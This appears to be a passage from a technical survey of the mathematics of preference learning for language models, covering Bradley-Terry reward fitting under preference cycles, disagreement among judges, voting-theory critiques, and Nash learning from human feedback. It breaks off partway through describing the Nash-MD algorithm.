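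Suppose judges choose A over B, B over C and A over C, each 73% of the time. The order A, B, C agrees with every majority, so there is no cycle. But the log odds of A over B, B over C and C over A are about 1, 1 and −1, and the Bradley-Terry model requires them to sum to zero. Given the first two percentages, A would have to beat C 88% of the time. If judges compare the three pairs equally often, the best-fitting rewards predict 66%, 66% and 80%. A policy trained on these rewards would still favour A, but by the wrong amount.

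The test applies only where comparisons form a loop. A prompt passes automatically if it has a single recorded pair, or if its pairs form a chain that never closes. Most preference datasets consist largely of such prompts, so a good fit on each prompt separately is almost no evidence of whether a reward exists.

### A loop in which each answer wins 60% of the time

If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time, both conditions fail. Each comparison has log odds of log(0.6/0.4) = 0.405, and the three sum to 1.22.

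If judges compare the pairs in such a loop equally often, the best-fitting rewards are three equal numbers, because each answer wins half of its comparisons overall. The reward model then predicts 50% for every pair. Its average loss is 0.693, while a model that predicted 60% would have a loss of 0.673. The difference is 0.020, or about 0.03 bits per comparison.

This predictive loss is small, but it is all the information the judges' comparisons contained about these answers. The reward model can do no better than guess, although someone who knew the loop could predict 60% of the choices. The loss also grows quickly with the margins, from about 0.0003 bits when each answer beats the next 51% of the time to 0.53 bits at 90%.

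Xing gives a general formula for the loss when choices are not too far from 50-50. It splits the log odds into a part that some set of rewards can reproduce and a remainder that only circulates around loops. The loss, in the natural-log units of the training objective, is roughly one eighth of the average squared remainder. For the 60% loop, this gives 0.405²/8, or 0.021, which is close to the exact figure.

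A preference model can represent a loop, in which answer A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, as three probabilities, one for each pair. Other ways to handle such a loop are to give each answer several numbers instead of one, or to train the policy directly on win probabilities.

### What the fit recovers when no reward fits

Training on data with loops still produces a reward model, and nothing in the procedure signals that anything is wrong. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar show what it converges to with unlimited data. Let p be the true probability that the first answer of a pair wins, and q the probability that the reward model predicts. Apart from a constant, the Bradley-Terry loss is proportional to the average over compared pairs of

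p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log[(1 − p)/(1 − q)],

which is the KL divergence between the true and the predicted choice. The fit is therefore the closest Bradley-Terry model to the true preferences, where each pair counts in proportion to how often judges compared it. A pair that they never compared doesn't count at all.

In the best fit, every answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, because the gradient with respect to each answer's reward is zero at the minimum. This assumes that each answer has its own adjustable reward; the shared parameters of a neural network may not allow an exact match. In the example where all three majorities were 73%, A won 146 of its 200 comparisons. The fitted 66% and 80% also give 146 wins, although neither matches the observed 73%.

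Pukdee and colleagues checked the theory on synthetic data with 16 possible answers. They altered a set of Bradley-Terry preferences so that no reward could reproduce them, while leaving the closest Bradley-Terry model unchanged, and trained a small neural network on both versions. As the number of comparisons grew from 128 to 131,072, the error in the learned reward fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on the altered data, much as it did on the original. But the average error in the predicted win probabilities was still 6.6 percentage points at the end, against 2.8 on the original data, because the network had learned the closest reward and even that could not reproduce the altered preferences.

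### A condition under which a reward always exists

Pukdee and colleagues also give a condition on the data that guarantees an exact fit. Picture two pools of answers to a prompt, one of winners and one of losers. If each recorded comparison combines a random draw from the winners with an independent random draw from the losers, the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly, and the reward of an answer is

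r(x, y) = log[p₊(y | x) / p₋(y | x)],

where p₊ and p₋ are its probabilities in the two pools.

Suppose the pool of winners is 60% A, 30% B and 10% C, and the pool of losers is 20% A, 30% B and 50% C. A beats B in a record with probability 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, and B beats A with probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. The odds favor A over B by 3 to 1, so the reward gap is log 3, or 1.10. The formula gives the same gap, since A's reward is log(0.6/0.2) = 1.10 and B's is log(0.3/0.3) = 0.

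A developer can meet this condition on purpose by taking every chosen answer from a strong model and every rejected answer from a weak one. But the reward then measures how much more likely the strong model is than the weak one to write a given answer, which may or may not correspond to the answer's quality.

Independence between winners and losers guarantees that a reward exists, but a reward can also exist without it. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, some dataset with independent winners and losers has the same win probabilities, but the actual dataset may not be that one. Pukdee and colleagues suggest treating strong violations of independence as a warning, for instance when someone produces the chosen answer by editing the rejected one. A reward can exist even then, because if judges compare each edited answer only with its original, the comparisons contain no loops and separate scores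 for each answer will fit them perfectly.

### Every majority is right and the fit is wrong

The 60% loop had no correct ranking to recover. Xing constructs a more troubling case, in which a correct ranking exists and judges get every pair right on average, but the fitted reward still ranks the wrong answer first.

The true rewards of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0. Judges have no defaults, but their attention varies between pairs. Perhaps C contains an error that is obvious next to B's correct version of the same passage and hard to spot next to A, which has a different structure. The log odds are attention times the reward gap. Xing scales them by a small number and notes that the result survives at a value of 0.4, which gives these figures when judges compare the pairs equally often:

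| Pair | True gap | Attention | Judges' actual choices | Choices predicted by the fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| A over C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% | 73% |
| B over C | 1 | 2 | 88% | 75% |

The fitted rewards are 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. In a hundred comparisons of each pair, A wins 60 + 60 = 120 and B wins 40 + 88 = 128. The fit must match these totals, so it gives B a higher reward than A, even though A wins 60 of their 100 comparisons.

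The loop sum shows the same thing. Going from A to B to C and back to A, the log odds are 0.4, 2 and −0.4, which sum to 2. Xing proves that when choices are close to 50-50, the Bradley-Terry fit is approximately a least-squares fit to the log odds. For three equally compared pairs, that means subtracting a third of the loop sum from each step. Here a third is 0.67, which is more than A's lead of 0.4 over B, so the lead changes sign. (The approximation puts B ahead by 0.27; the exact figure is 0.12.)

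KL-regularised training can magnify an error of 0.12. If the reference policy gives A and B equally often and λ = 0.1, the optimal policy for the fitted rewards gives B more than three times as often as A, whereas the optimal policy for the true rewards almost always gives A. The error is hard to detect during training because it raises the training loss by only about 0.06 bits per comparison.

A Bradley-Terry fit can contradict a majority even without uneven attention. Liu, Long and colleagues describe five judges, two of whom always rank the answers A, B, C and three of whom always rank them C, A, B. C beats each of the other answers by three votes to two, and A beats B unanimously. These majorities form no cycle, so a score that agrees with all of them exists. But the Bradley-Terry fit ranks A first because A has more wins in total, 7 out of 10 against C's 6.

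### Which pairs the judges compare

When the Bradley-Terry model holds and the comparisons connect all the answers, the choice of pairs affects how quickly the rewards become precise but not the values they converge to. When the model fails, those values also depend on which pairs the judges see and how often. The next table uses the judges' percentages from Xing's example and varies only how often they see each pair.

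| Comparisons | Reward of A | Reward of B | Reward of C | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs equally often | 0.98 | 1.11 | 0 | B |
| A–B twice as often as each other pair | 1.09 | 1.00 | 0 | A |
| A–C and B–C only | 0.4 | 2 | 0 | B |
| A–B and B–C only | 2.4 | 2 | 0 | A |
| A–B and A–C only | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | A |

A moves into first place once judges compare it with B about 1.4 times as often as each of the other pairs. (The threshold is twice as often when the log odds are close to zero.) In the last three rows, the compared pairs form no loop, so the rewards exactly reproduce the percentages for those pairs. But the rows differ on whether A scores higher than B, and one gives B and C the same reward, even though judges agree on that pair 88% of the time.

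If a developer samples answers from the current policy, the pairs depend on what that policy tends to write. A new policy can therefore change the fitted ranking, even if the judges' preferences stay the same and nobody chooses the pairs badly.

*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* shows how much the ranking can change. Its theorems are about IPO, which rewards an answer for its average win rate against the sampled opponents. The Bradley-Terry fit ranks answers in the same order if both answers in each pair are drawn independently from one distribution, because matching each answer's predicted total wins to its observed total then gives a higher reward to an answer with a higher average win rate. The rankings in these theorems therefore also apply to the Bradley-Terry fit under that condition, but the sizes of the gaps between rewards do not.

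For any number of answers above two, the paper constructs cycle-free preferences under which the best answer can rank anywhere except last, depending on the sampling distribution. An answer that beats all the others can't rank last because its average win rate is above one half, while the average over all answers, weighted by how often they appear, is exactly one half, so some other answer must do worse. A suitable distribution can always put such an answer first, for example by drawing it most of the time, so that every other answer mostly faces an opponent it loses to. But this requires the developer to know roughly which answers are best before collecting the comparisons.

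The same paper identifies a condition, strong transitivity, under which the order is right for any sampling distribution. It requires that if A ranks above B and B above C, then A beats C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. This is weaker than the Bradley-Terry model, in which the other two rates determine exactly how often A beats C. The example with three majorities of 73% satisfies strong transitivity. Xing's doesn't, since A beats C only 60% of the time while B beats C 88% of the time. A developer who needs only the right order can therefore tolerate many departures from Bradley-Terry, but not one where judges overlook a large difference in one pair that they notice in another.

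### Cycles become almost certain with many answers

Liu, Long and colleagues prove that with at least three judges, the probability that preferences contain a cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of answers grows. They conclude that reward models cannot fully capture human preferences.

In the simplest version, each judge independently picks a complete ranking, and all rankings are equally likely. Three judges can rank three answers in 6³ = 216 ways, and 12 of these, or one in 18, produce a cycle. The proof splits a long list of answers into separate groups of three. The groups are independent, so the probability that none contains a cycle is 17/18 raised to the power of the number of groups. This gives a lower bound on the chance of a cycle of about 44% for 30 answers, 85% for 100 and 99.7% for 300. The true probabilities are higher because the proof ignores cycles that cross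 between groups.

If all rankings are equally likely, no answer is better than any other. The theorem also extends to the Luce model, which allows some answers to be better by giving each one a positive weight. A judge picks a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then a second choice from the remaining answers in the same way, and so on. The extension requires the weights to stay between two fixed limits as the number of answers grows.

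This assumption undercuts the conclusion about reward models. Under the Luce model, the probability that a judge ranks A above B is A's weight divided by the sum of A's and B's weights, which is the Bradley-Terry model with the logarithm of the weight as the reward. A reward therefore fits the whole population of judges perfectly, and every loop sums to zero. The cycles appear only because a small panel of judges is a noisy sample of that population. The theorem shows that a score cannot match every majority in such a panel, but a developer may not want it to, since some of those majorities arise by chance.

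If the weights differ and the list of answers stays the same, adding judges makes cycles disappear. The theorem covers the opposite case, in which the panel is fixed and the list grows. Because the weights stay within fixed limits, a longer list has more answers of almost equal quality, and a few judges can easily get their order wrong. The guarantee weakens quickly as the panel grows. If the largest weight is twice the smallest, the bound in the proof reaches 50% at about 29,000 answers for three judges and about 17 million for five. These bounds are crude, and cycles will be common in much shorter lists.

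The theorem also requires every judge to rank every answer, but labellers usually rank only a few, as the authors acknowledge. If three equally good answers get one label per pair, each from a different judge, two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles. These cycles are label noise and are not evidence of what people value.

Real judges may also disagree in more structured ways than the Luce model allows, which could make cycles rarer or more persistent. Suppose judges care only about an answer's length, and each likes an answer less the further it is from their ideal length. The economist Duncan Black showed in the 1940s that the majority preferences of an odd number of such voters never cycle. But if a third of the population holds each of the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, the population itself has a cycle, and adding more judges will not remove it. Liu, Long and colleagues simulated populations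 with random shares of the six possible rankings of three answers, and about 6% had a cycle, though human opinions need not be distributed that way.

### One cycle among thousands of triples

Even a real cycle may have little effect on training. The theorem concerns the probability of at least one cycle among all the answers, and the number of groups of three that could form one grows very fast as answers are added. A hundred answers contain 161,700 such groups. With three judges and all rankings equally likely, about 9,000 of these groups would be cycles on average, and the other 94% would be consistent. If only one group in a thousand were a cycle, there would still be about 160 cycles.

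Cycles matter less when they occur only among bad answers. Three bad answers can beat each other in a circle while a fourth beats all of them, and a policy that learns to give the fourth answer is unaffected by the cycle. But Liu, Long and colleagues also prove that, under their assumptions, the probability that some answer beats all the others falls towards zero as the number of answers grows, so a long enough list will usually have a cycle at the top as well. For three judges, this probability is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of answers, so halving it takes about four times as many answers.

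The seriousness of a cycle also depends on its margins. A loop of 51% majorities causes a reward model almost no error, because whichever answer the policy gives, barely more than half of the judges would have preferred another. A loop of 90% majorities would be a serious failure. Both count as one cycle in the theorem, and the paper that proves it lists the size of the resulting error as an open problem. Xing's formula partly solves this by converting log odds into a loss per comparison, and Xing has applied it to real votes on chatbots. But the average loss can be small even when the top of the ranking is reversed, as the example with A, B and C shows, so a developer would also need to check the pairs that determine which answer the policy gives.

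## Mathematical results: fitting one reward to people who disagree

If all the labels come from one person, we can read the reward as how much that person values each answer. But preference datasets pool the choices of many people, and the reward model's input is only a prompt and an answer. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a choice but is missing from that input, such as who the judge is or which instructions they were following. A single reward has to combine all of this into one number per answer, and the loss function determines how.

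Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Leaving the grant out helps the majority slightly and hurts poorer students badly. But each user's choice counts the same however much it affects them, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out.

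### The fit ranks answers by Borda score

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry fit to such data ranks answers by their Borda scores. The theorem assumes unlimited labels, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a separately adjustable reward for each answer. The proof starts from the matching of predicted to actual wins from the previous section. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give the last step in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. An answer with reward t has a predicted win rate equal to the average of σ(t − r(z)) over its opponents z. This average rises with t, so an answer that wins more often must have a higher reward. Ernst Zermelo knew the matching property, but the early versions assumed that the Bradley-Terry model was true, whereas the ranking result holds for any mixture of people.

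A high Borda score doesn't imply a high average value. Suppose that people almost always choose the answer they value more, and that they fall into two groups:

| Group | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of people | 0.6 | 0.5 | A |
| 40% of people | 0 | 1 | B |
| Average | 0.36 | 0.70 | A wins 60% |

The fitted reward is higher for A than for B by log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. If the reference policy gives each answer half the time and λ = 0.1, the optimal policy gives A 98% of the time. Each member of the larger group gains 0.1 from getting A instead of B, while each member of the smaller group loses 1.

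This example works only if people almost always choose the option they prefer. If everyone instead chose by the Bradley-Terry formula with κ = 1, the larger group would pick A only 52% of the time, because a gap of 0.1 hardly affects their choices, and the smaller group would pick A 27% of the time. A would win 42% of comparisons, and the fit would correctly rank B first. The fit ranks A first only when κ exceeds about 16.

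But noise doesn't always help. Suppose κ = 1, a third of people choose A over B 90% of the time, and the rest choose A 30% of the time. The overall split is exactly even, although A's average reward is 0.17 higher. If A and B swap roles, B's average reward is 0.17 higher and the split is still even.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the order of average values from choices alone. The votes in the table would be the same if the larger group preferred A by 1 and the smaller group preferred B by 0.1, but A would then have the higher average. An algorithm that receives only the votes must give the same ranking in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for anonymous labels and shows that DPO also follows the Borda score.

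The order is right under some conditions, such as when hidden context adds random variation to each answer's value, independently and with the same distribution for every answer. That describes a careless judge better than two groups with opposite tastes. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) recovers the order of average values under different assumptions by replacing the logistic loss with a classification loss. In simulations with artificial personas, this reduced disagreement with the population's true preferences from 12% to 8%. Its assumptions must exclude populations like the one in the table, because a classification loss on that pair is lowest when the reward ranks the answer preferred by the 60% higher.

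The average isn't obviously the better target. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that an answer's Borda score is the average percentile at which people place it among all the answers. Using percentiles gives less weight to extreme values, which hurts the students who need the grant. But averaging people's values favours whoever has the most extreme preferences, which could be dangerous, and it assumes that one person's values can be compared with another's. Halpern and colleagues say the Borda rule favours broadly acceptable answers, while its critics say it rewards blandness.

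### Copies and false votes

Of the five judges in the previous section, two ranked the answers A, B, C and three ranked them C, A, B. The fit put A first, with 7 wins to C's 6, although a majority preferred C to each of the other answers. Suppose that the three judges value C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0, while the other two value A at 0.2, B at 0.1 and C at 0. Then C has by far the highest average value, 0.6 against 0.14 for A.

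A ranks first only because B is included. Without B, C would win. Every judge places B directly below A, as they might if B were a slightly clumsy paraphrase of A. Halpern and colleagues consider this sensitivity to near-copies, or clones, a natural problem for language models, which often express one answer in many ways. The reward then depends partly on how many versions of each answer happen to be in the sample.

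The three judges who favour C could also make it win by lying. If they claim to prefer B to A, A's wins fall from 7 to 4, B's rise to 5, and C comes first with 6. Voting theorists have long known that the Borda rule gives voters a reason to misreport their preferences, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that reward fitting has the same problem.

### Predicting a distribution of rewards

As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning (DPL), in which the model outputs a range of possible rewards for each answer. In one version, the output is a mean m and a standard deviation s, and

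P(A beats B) = Φ([m(A) − m(B)] / √[s(A)² + s(B)²]),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is Thurstone's model with a separate spread for each answer. Another version gives a probability to each of several evenly spaced rewards. Both learn from ordinary pairwise choices by maximum likelihood.

The spreads provide a measure of hidden context for a whole dataset:

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average of s²).

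It is 1 if each answer has a single definite reward, and it falls as the distributions widen.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested DPL on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. Judges chose the more helpful answer for half of its pairs and the less harmful one for the other half. A model trained on the mixture doesn't receive the criterion used for each pair. The team also collected jailbreak prompts, which are meant to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and measured how often an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

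| Training data | r², normal version | r², evenly spaced version | Harmful answer scored higher (ordinary model) | Accuracy on helpfulness (ordinary model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 | 25.1% | 68.2% |

In both versions, r² was lowest on the mixture, so DPL detected the conflict between the criteria without being given any information about it. Its mean rewards were no safer than those of the ordinary model, and favoured the harmful answer 30.5% of the time in the normal version and 32.1% in the evenly spaced one. Scoring each answer by a pessimistic value, the first percentile of its distribution, reduced these rates to 20.3% and 13.4%, because it penalises answers that are good by one criterion and terrible by the other. Accuracy on helpfulness was then 66.4% and 66.2%,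 about two points below the ordinary model.

DPL cannot recover average values either, because the impossibility result applies to every algorithm that uses only choices. DPL's formula also treats the rewards of the two answers as independent, although someone who likes one formal answer will probably like another. A wide distribution could come from careless judges or from people who firmly disagree. A developer would want to average out carelessness, but might respond to firm disagreement by training different models for different people.

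### Three explanations for an even split

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, study what can be learned about the source of disagreement. Suppose half of the labels for a pair favour A and half favour B. Everyone's preference might change at random from one occasion to the next. Half the people might firmly prefer A and the other half B. Or nobody might have a preference, and people pick at random because the form makes them choose. A developer who collects single anonymous labels can't tell these three cases apart, however many labels they collect.

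Two changes to the form can tell them apart:

| Explanation | Two people disagree | One person disagrees with their earlier choice | "No preference", if offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing whims | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two firm camps | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| No preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

To tell firm camps, whims and a lack of preference apart, a developer needs both to ask the same person twice and to offer a "no preference" option. Asking twice identifies only the firm camps, and the option identifies only the lack of preference.

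Uneven splits are ambiguous too. If A wins 70% of the time, 70% of people could firmly prefer A and 30% firmly prefer B. Or 40% could prefer A while the other 60% have no preference and split evenly.

To derive the rule for repeated questions, we label a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1. A person's lean L is the average label they would give if they judged the pair many times. L is 1 for someone who always picks A and 0 for someone who picks each answer half the time. The product of two labels is +1 if they agree and −1 if they disagree, so the probability of disagreement is (1 − E)/2, where E is the expected product.

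Labels from two different people are independent, so their expected product is the square of the average lean, E[L]². Two labels from one person share the same lean, so their expected product is L², which averages E[L²] over the population. Hence

D_diff = (1 − E[L]²) / 2

D_same = (1 − E[L²]) / 2

D_diff − D_same = (E[L²] − E[L]²) / 2 = Var(L) / 2.

The persistent part of the disagreement is the variance of people's leans, which is twice the difference between how often two people disagree and how often one person disagrees with themselves. It is 0 if everyone leans the same way by the same amount, and 1 if people split into two equal and firm camps. In the earlier example with a firm 60–40 split, two people disagree 48% of the time and nobody disagrees with themselves, so the persistent part is 2 × (0.48 − 0) = 0.96.

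The labellers for InstructGPT disagreed with each other about 27% of the time. How much of this disagreement was persistent depends on how often they contradicted their own earlier choices, ranging from all of it if they never did to none of it if they did so 27% of the time.

The derivation assumes that a person's second judgement is independent of the first, given their lean. A judge who remembers the first choice and repeats it for consistency will make an arbitrary choice look like a firm preference. Saravanan and colleagues also assume that people without a preference pick each answer equally often. If such people tend to click on the first answer, ordinary labels become even harder to interpret. Two judges may also disagree persistently because they understood the instructions differently, not because they have different values.

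Diagnosing a single pair can take a lot of data. Suppose a developer sets thresholds for how much persistent disagreement and how much lack of preference to tolerate, and the true values for one pair are at least 0.1 away from those thresholds. Saravanan and colleagues prove that about 61,000 ordinary labels, 15,000 repeated judgements and 1,000 labels with the extra option are enough to classify this pair correctly with 95% confidence. These bounds are conservative, and in their simulations, 512 ordinary labels per pair and at most 64 of each other kind were enough for reliable results.

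Estimating the average over a dataset takes much less labeling, because the rule also holds for average rates. A developer could show each of several thousand pairs to two people, then show it to one of them again later.

### What choices among three answers add

Even if we know that a population contains two groups, it can be impossible to learn what each group wants from one pairwise choice per person, even with infinitely many people. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024) show this in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*. Suppose each person's reward is a weighted sum of features, η · φ(x, y), and half the population has weights η while the other half has −η. For example, half may like long answers exactly as much as the others dislike them. If the first half's reward for A exceeds its reward for B by g, it chooses A with probability σ(g), where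 σ is the logistic function, and the other half chooses A with probability σ(−g). These probabilities average to 50% for every pair, just as they would if nobody cared about length.

Suppose each person chooses once among a long, a medium and a short answer. If nobody cares about length, each answer gets a third of the choices. If half the people prefer long answers and the other half prefer short ones, few choose the medium answer. For example, when the length feature is 1 for the long answer, 0 for the medium and −1 for the short, and the two camps have weights of 2 and −2, the long and short answers get 44% each and the medium one gets 12%.

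Chidambaram and colleagues use a theorem from econometrics to show that choices among three or more answers can identify the whole distribution of weights. This requires the reward to be a weighted sum of known features that vary enough in every direction. The answers people see must not depend on their tastes, and very extreme weights must be sufficiently rare. The alternative is to ask each person about many different pairs, but the number of pairs needed grows with the number of features, which may be in the thousands.

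They also tested the idea on three simulated personality types, two of them exact opposites, with each user making one choice. Their algorithm estimates how likely each user is to belong to each type and trains one policy per type with DPO. For the two opposed types, accuracy rose from 51.5% and 55.0% with pairs to 58.4% for both with triples. For the third type, it fell from 65.1% to 63.4%. Some of the improvement may come from the extra information in each label, since picking the best of three answers gives the result of two comparisons. Policies trained with known types and plenty of data reached 71% to 77%.

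Pairwise comparisons also don't reveal how a person's values for different answers are related. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) models the values that a randomly chosen person gives to the answers as jointly normal, with a correlation for each pair of answers. If all the means are equal, every pairwise comparison splits 50–50, whatever the correlations. The paper proves that for any means, infinitely many sets of parameters produce the same pairwise choices. Choices among three answers determine the means and correlations, except for the zero point, the scale, and any variation that shifts all of a person's values equally.

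The classic example is a choice of buses, but the same thing happens with paraphrases. Suppose answers A and A′ are almost identical, B is different, and people split evenly on every pair. In a three-way choice, each answer would get a third of the votes if people's values for the three were independent, but if A and A′ are interchangeable, B gets half and the other two get a quarter each. Correlations between people's values for different answers matter for personalisation because they determine what one choice implies about a person's other preferences.

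According to *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, even minimal information about the judges improves training, and complete feedback from every type of person is enough to learn the policy with the highest average reward.

### The critique from voting theory and a reply

Voting theorists evaluate rules by axioms. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if the majority preferences form a ranking, the rule returns that ranking. Condorcet consistency requires the rule to put an answer first if it beats every other answer by majority. Majority consistency requires the rule to put an answer first if more than half of the voters do. The fit for the five judges violates all three axioms, since each requires C to come first.

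Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, ask why reward fitting works well in practice if it fails such basic tests. They answer that in practice each pair usually gets at most one label, so its recorded win rate is either 0% or 100%. They prove that when this holds for every pair, the fit satisfies pairwise majority consistency and Condorcet consistency, even if the Bradley-Terry model is false and the labels contain cycles.

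The reason is easiest to see when every pair has exactly one label, because the fit then ranks answers by their number of wins. An answer that beats all the others has the most wins, and if the labels form a complete ranking, the win counts follow the same order.

But when each pair gets only one label, the majority for that pair is just the person who judged it. The theorem guarantees that the fit agrees with the recorded labels, which is much weaker than agreeing with most people. Suppose each pair goes to one of the five judges, chosen independently at random. A always beats B, and C beats each of the others with probability 60%, so C wins both of its comparisons only 36% of the time. A comes first 40% of the time, and the labels form a cycle the remaining 24%. The fit always satisfies both axioms with respect to the labels, but it usually fails to put C, the majority's favourite, first.

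The condition also does not determine the size of the rewards, because labels that form a complete ranking do not limit the gaps between rewards. When a prompt has only one recorded pair, as many do, both axioms require only that the chosen answer score higher. This does little to constrain how the reward model will score new answers, which is what matters in practice.

For pairs with several labels, Xiao and colleagues suggest replacing the labels with the majority's choice before fitting. This implements the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many others they beat by majority, and it satisfies all three axioms. In the example with five judges, C now comes first. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs many more labels. It also discards the size of each majority. In the example with two groups, A would win 100% of the time instead of 60%, so the minority's strong preference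 for B would have no effect. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers already reduce their labels to majority votes.

A larger reward model cannot resolve a real conflict between judges. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) divides a reward model's avoidable loss into two parts. The first arises when the model's features are too coarse to tell answers apart, and the second when no single reward fits the judges' pooled choices. Finer features reduce the first part but can increase the second, because they can separate answers among which the pooled choices form a cycle. In the paper's experiments, the total loss was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. With perfect fitting, finer features could never raise the total, because they can reproduce any reward that coarser ones allow, so the increases at finer levels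 presumably come from imperfect training.

Xiao and colleagues also question whether a language model should pick a winner at all, since it can give different answers at different times. They propose an axiom called group preference matching, which sets a target for how often the language model gives each answer. To calculate the target, they divide the population into groups that the Bradley-Terry model can describe, find the mix of answers that matches each group's preferences, and average these mixes in proportion to group size. For the five judges, the target is C 60% of the time, A 40% and B never. The standard fit violates this axiom. With λ = 1 and a reference policy that gives each answer equally often, it produces a policy that gives A 51% of the time, C 38% and B 11%, even though every judge prefers A to B. Xiao and colleagues suggest approximating the target by the share of people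 who rank each answer first, which requires several people to rank the same answers.

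## Mathematical results: training on win probabilities instead of a score

All the methods described so far give each answer a score, even when no set of scores fits the judges' choices. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) instead train a preference model that compares two answers directly, without scoring each one. They then look for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time.

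A preference model can represent loops, and it also depends less than a fitted reward does on which pairs the judges see most often. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the learned win probability for each pair is correct, however rarely the pair comes up. Munos and colleagues acknowledge that with limited data, accuracy for a pair still depends on how much data there is on that pair and similar ones.

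### A game between two policies

Write P(π beats π′) for the probability that a judge prefers an answer drawn from π to one drawn from π′. One player chooses π and receives this probability as a payoff. The other chooses π′ and receives the remainder, 1 − P(π beats π′). Nash learning seeks the policy with the best worst case:

maximise over π the minimum over π′ of P(π beats π′).

When both players use such a policy, neither can gain by switching alone. This is called a Nash equilibrium. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every two-player game with finitely many options has an equilibrium if one player's gain is the other's loss and both may choose at random. Limiting the length of answers makes the number of options finite. In a game that meets these conditions, the highest payoff v that the first player can guarantee equals the lowest payoff that the second can hold the first to. Here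 the players are interchangeable, so the second can also guarantee v, which holds the first to 1 − v. Therefore v = 1 − v, and v is one half.

Voting theorists already knew this rule. Germain Kreweras described it in 1965, and Peter Fishburn analysed it in 1984 under the name maximal lotteries, because the result is a lottery over the candidates and not always a single winner.

In the loop where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time, suppose a policy gives the three answers with probabilities a, b and c. Against an opponent who always answers A, the policy wins 50% of the time when it answers A, 40% when it answers B and 60% when it answers C, so it wins at least half overall only if c ≥ b. Similarly, it needs a ≥ c against an opponent who always answers B, and b ≥ a against one who always answers C. Only equal probabilities meet all three conditions, so the equilibrium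 policy gives each answer a third of the time.

If the majorities in a loop differ in size, the equilibrium gives each answer a probability proportional to the margin between the other two. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time. The margins above one half are 40, 10 and 10 points, so the equilibrium gives C two thirds of the time and A and B a sixth each. A Bradley-Terry fit to equally frequent comparisons would rank A first, because A wins 65% of its comparisons on average. But a policy that always gave A would lose to C 60% of the time.

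When one answer, W, beats every other by majority, the only equilibrium is a policy that always gives W. That policy wins at least half the time against any opponent, and a policy that sometimes gives anything else loses to it more than half the time. This holds even if the other answers beat one another in a loop. Liu, Long and colleagues also prove that if no answer beats every other and no two answers tie, the equilibrium is a mixture of answers.

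For the five judges from the earlier sections, Nash learning therefore always gives C, the majority's favourite, while the reward fit puts A first. Nash learning would still give C without B, the near-copy of A.

When the Bradley-Terry model holds and the policy is unrestricted, reward maximisation and Nash learning both select the answer with the highest reward. They can differ when the choice of policies is limited. Suppose one policy's answers have a reward of 10 in 30% of cases and −1 in the rest, while another policy's answers always have a reward of 0. The first policy has a higher average reward, 2.3, but wins only 49% of comparisons, so reward maximisation selects the first policy and Nash learning selects the second.

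### The game with a KL penalty

A preference model, like a reward model, is reliable only on text resembling its training data. Munos and colleagues therefore penalise both players for moving away from the reference policy. The first player's payoff becomes

P(π beats π′) − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + λ · KL(π′ ‖ π_ref).

They prove that this game has exactly one equilibrium, which satisfies

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(P(y beats π*) / λ),

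where ∝ means "proportional to" and P(y beats π*) is the win rate of answer y against the equilibrium policy. This is the formula for the optimal policy in RLHF with a win rate in place of the reward. IPO also uses a win rate, but against a fixed set of opponents, whereas here the opponent is the policy itself.

With only two answers, the two methods agree. If A wins 51% of the time, λ is 0.1 and the reference policy gives each answer half the time, the equilibrium policy gives A 52.5% of the time. That share approaches 100% only as λ approaches zero.

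With more answers, π* appears on both sides of the equation, and finding it usually requires repeated updates. Simple self-play, in which a policy trains against its latest version, can cycle. A policy that gives A too often makes C the best reply, more C makes B the best reply, and more B makes A the best reply again. For many standard algorithms, only the average of all the policies from training is guaranteed to converge. To use that average, a developer would have to keep every past version of the language model.

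### Nash-MD step by step

Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, avoids this by pulling the opponent towards the reference policy. (MD stands for mirror descent, a family of optimisation methods.) Each round has four steps, with η as the step size:

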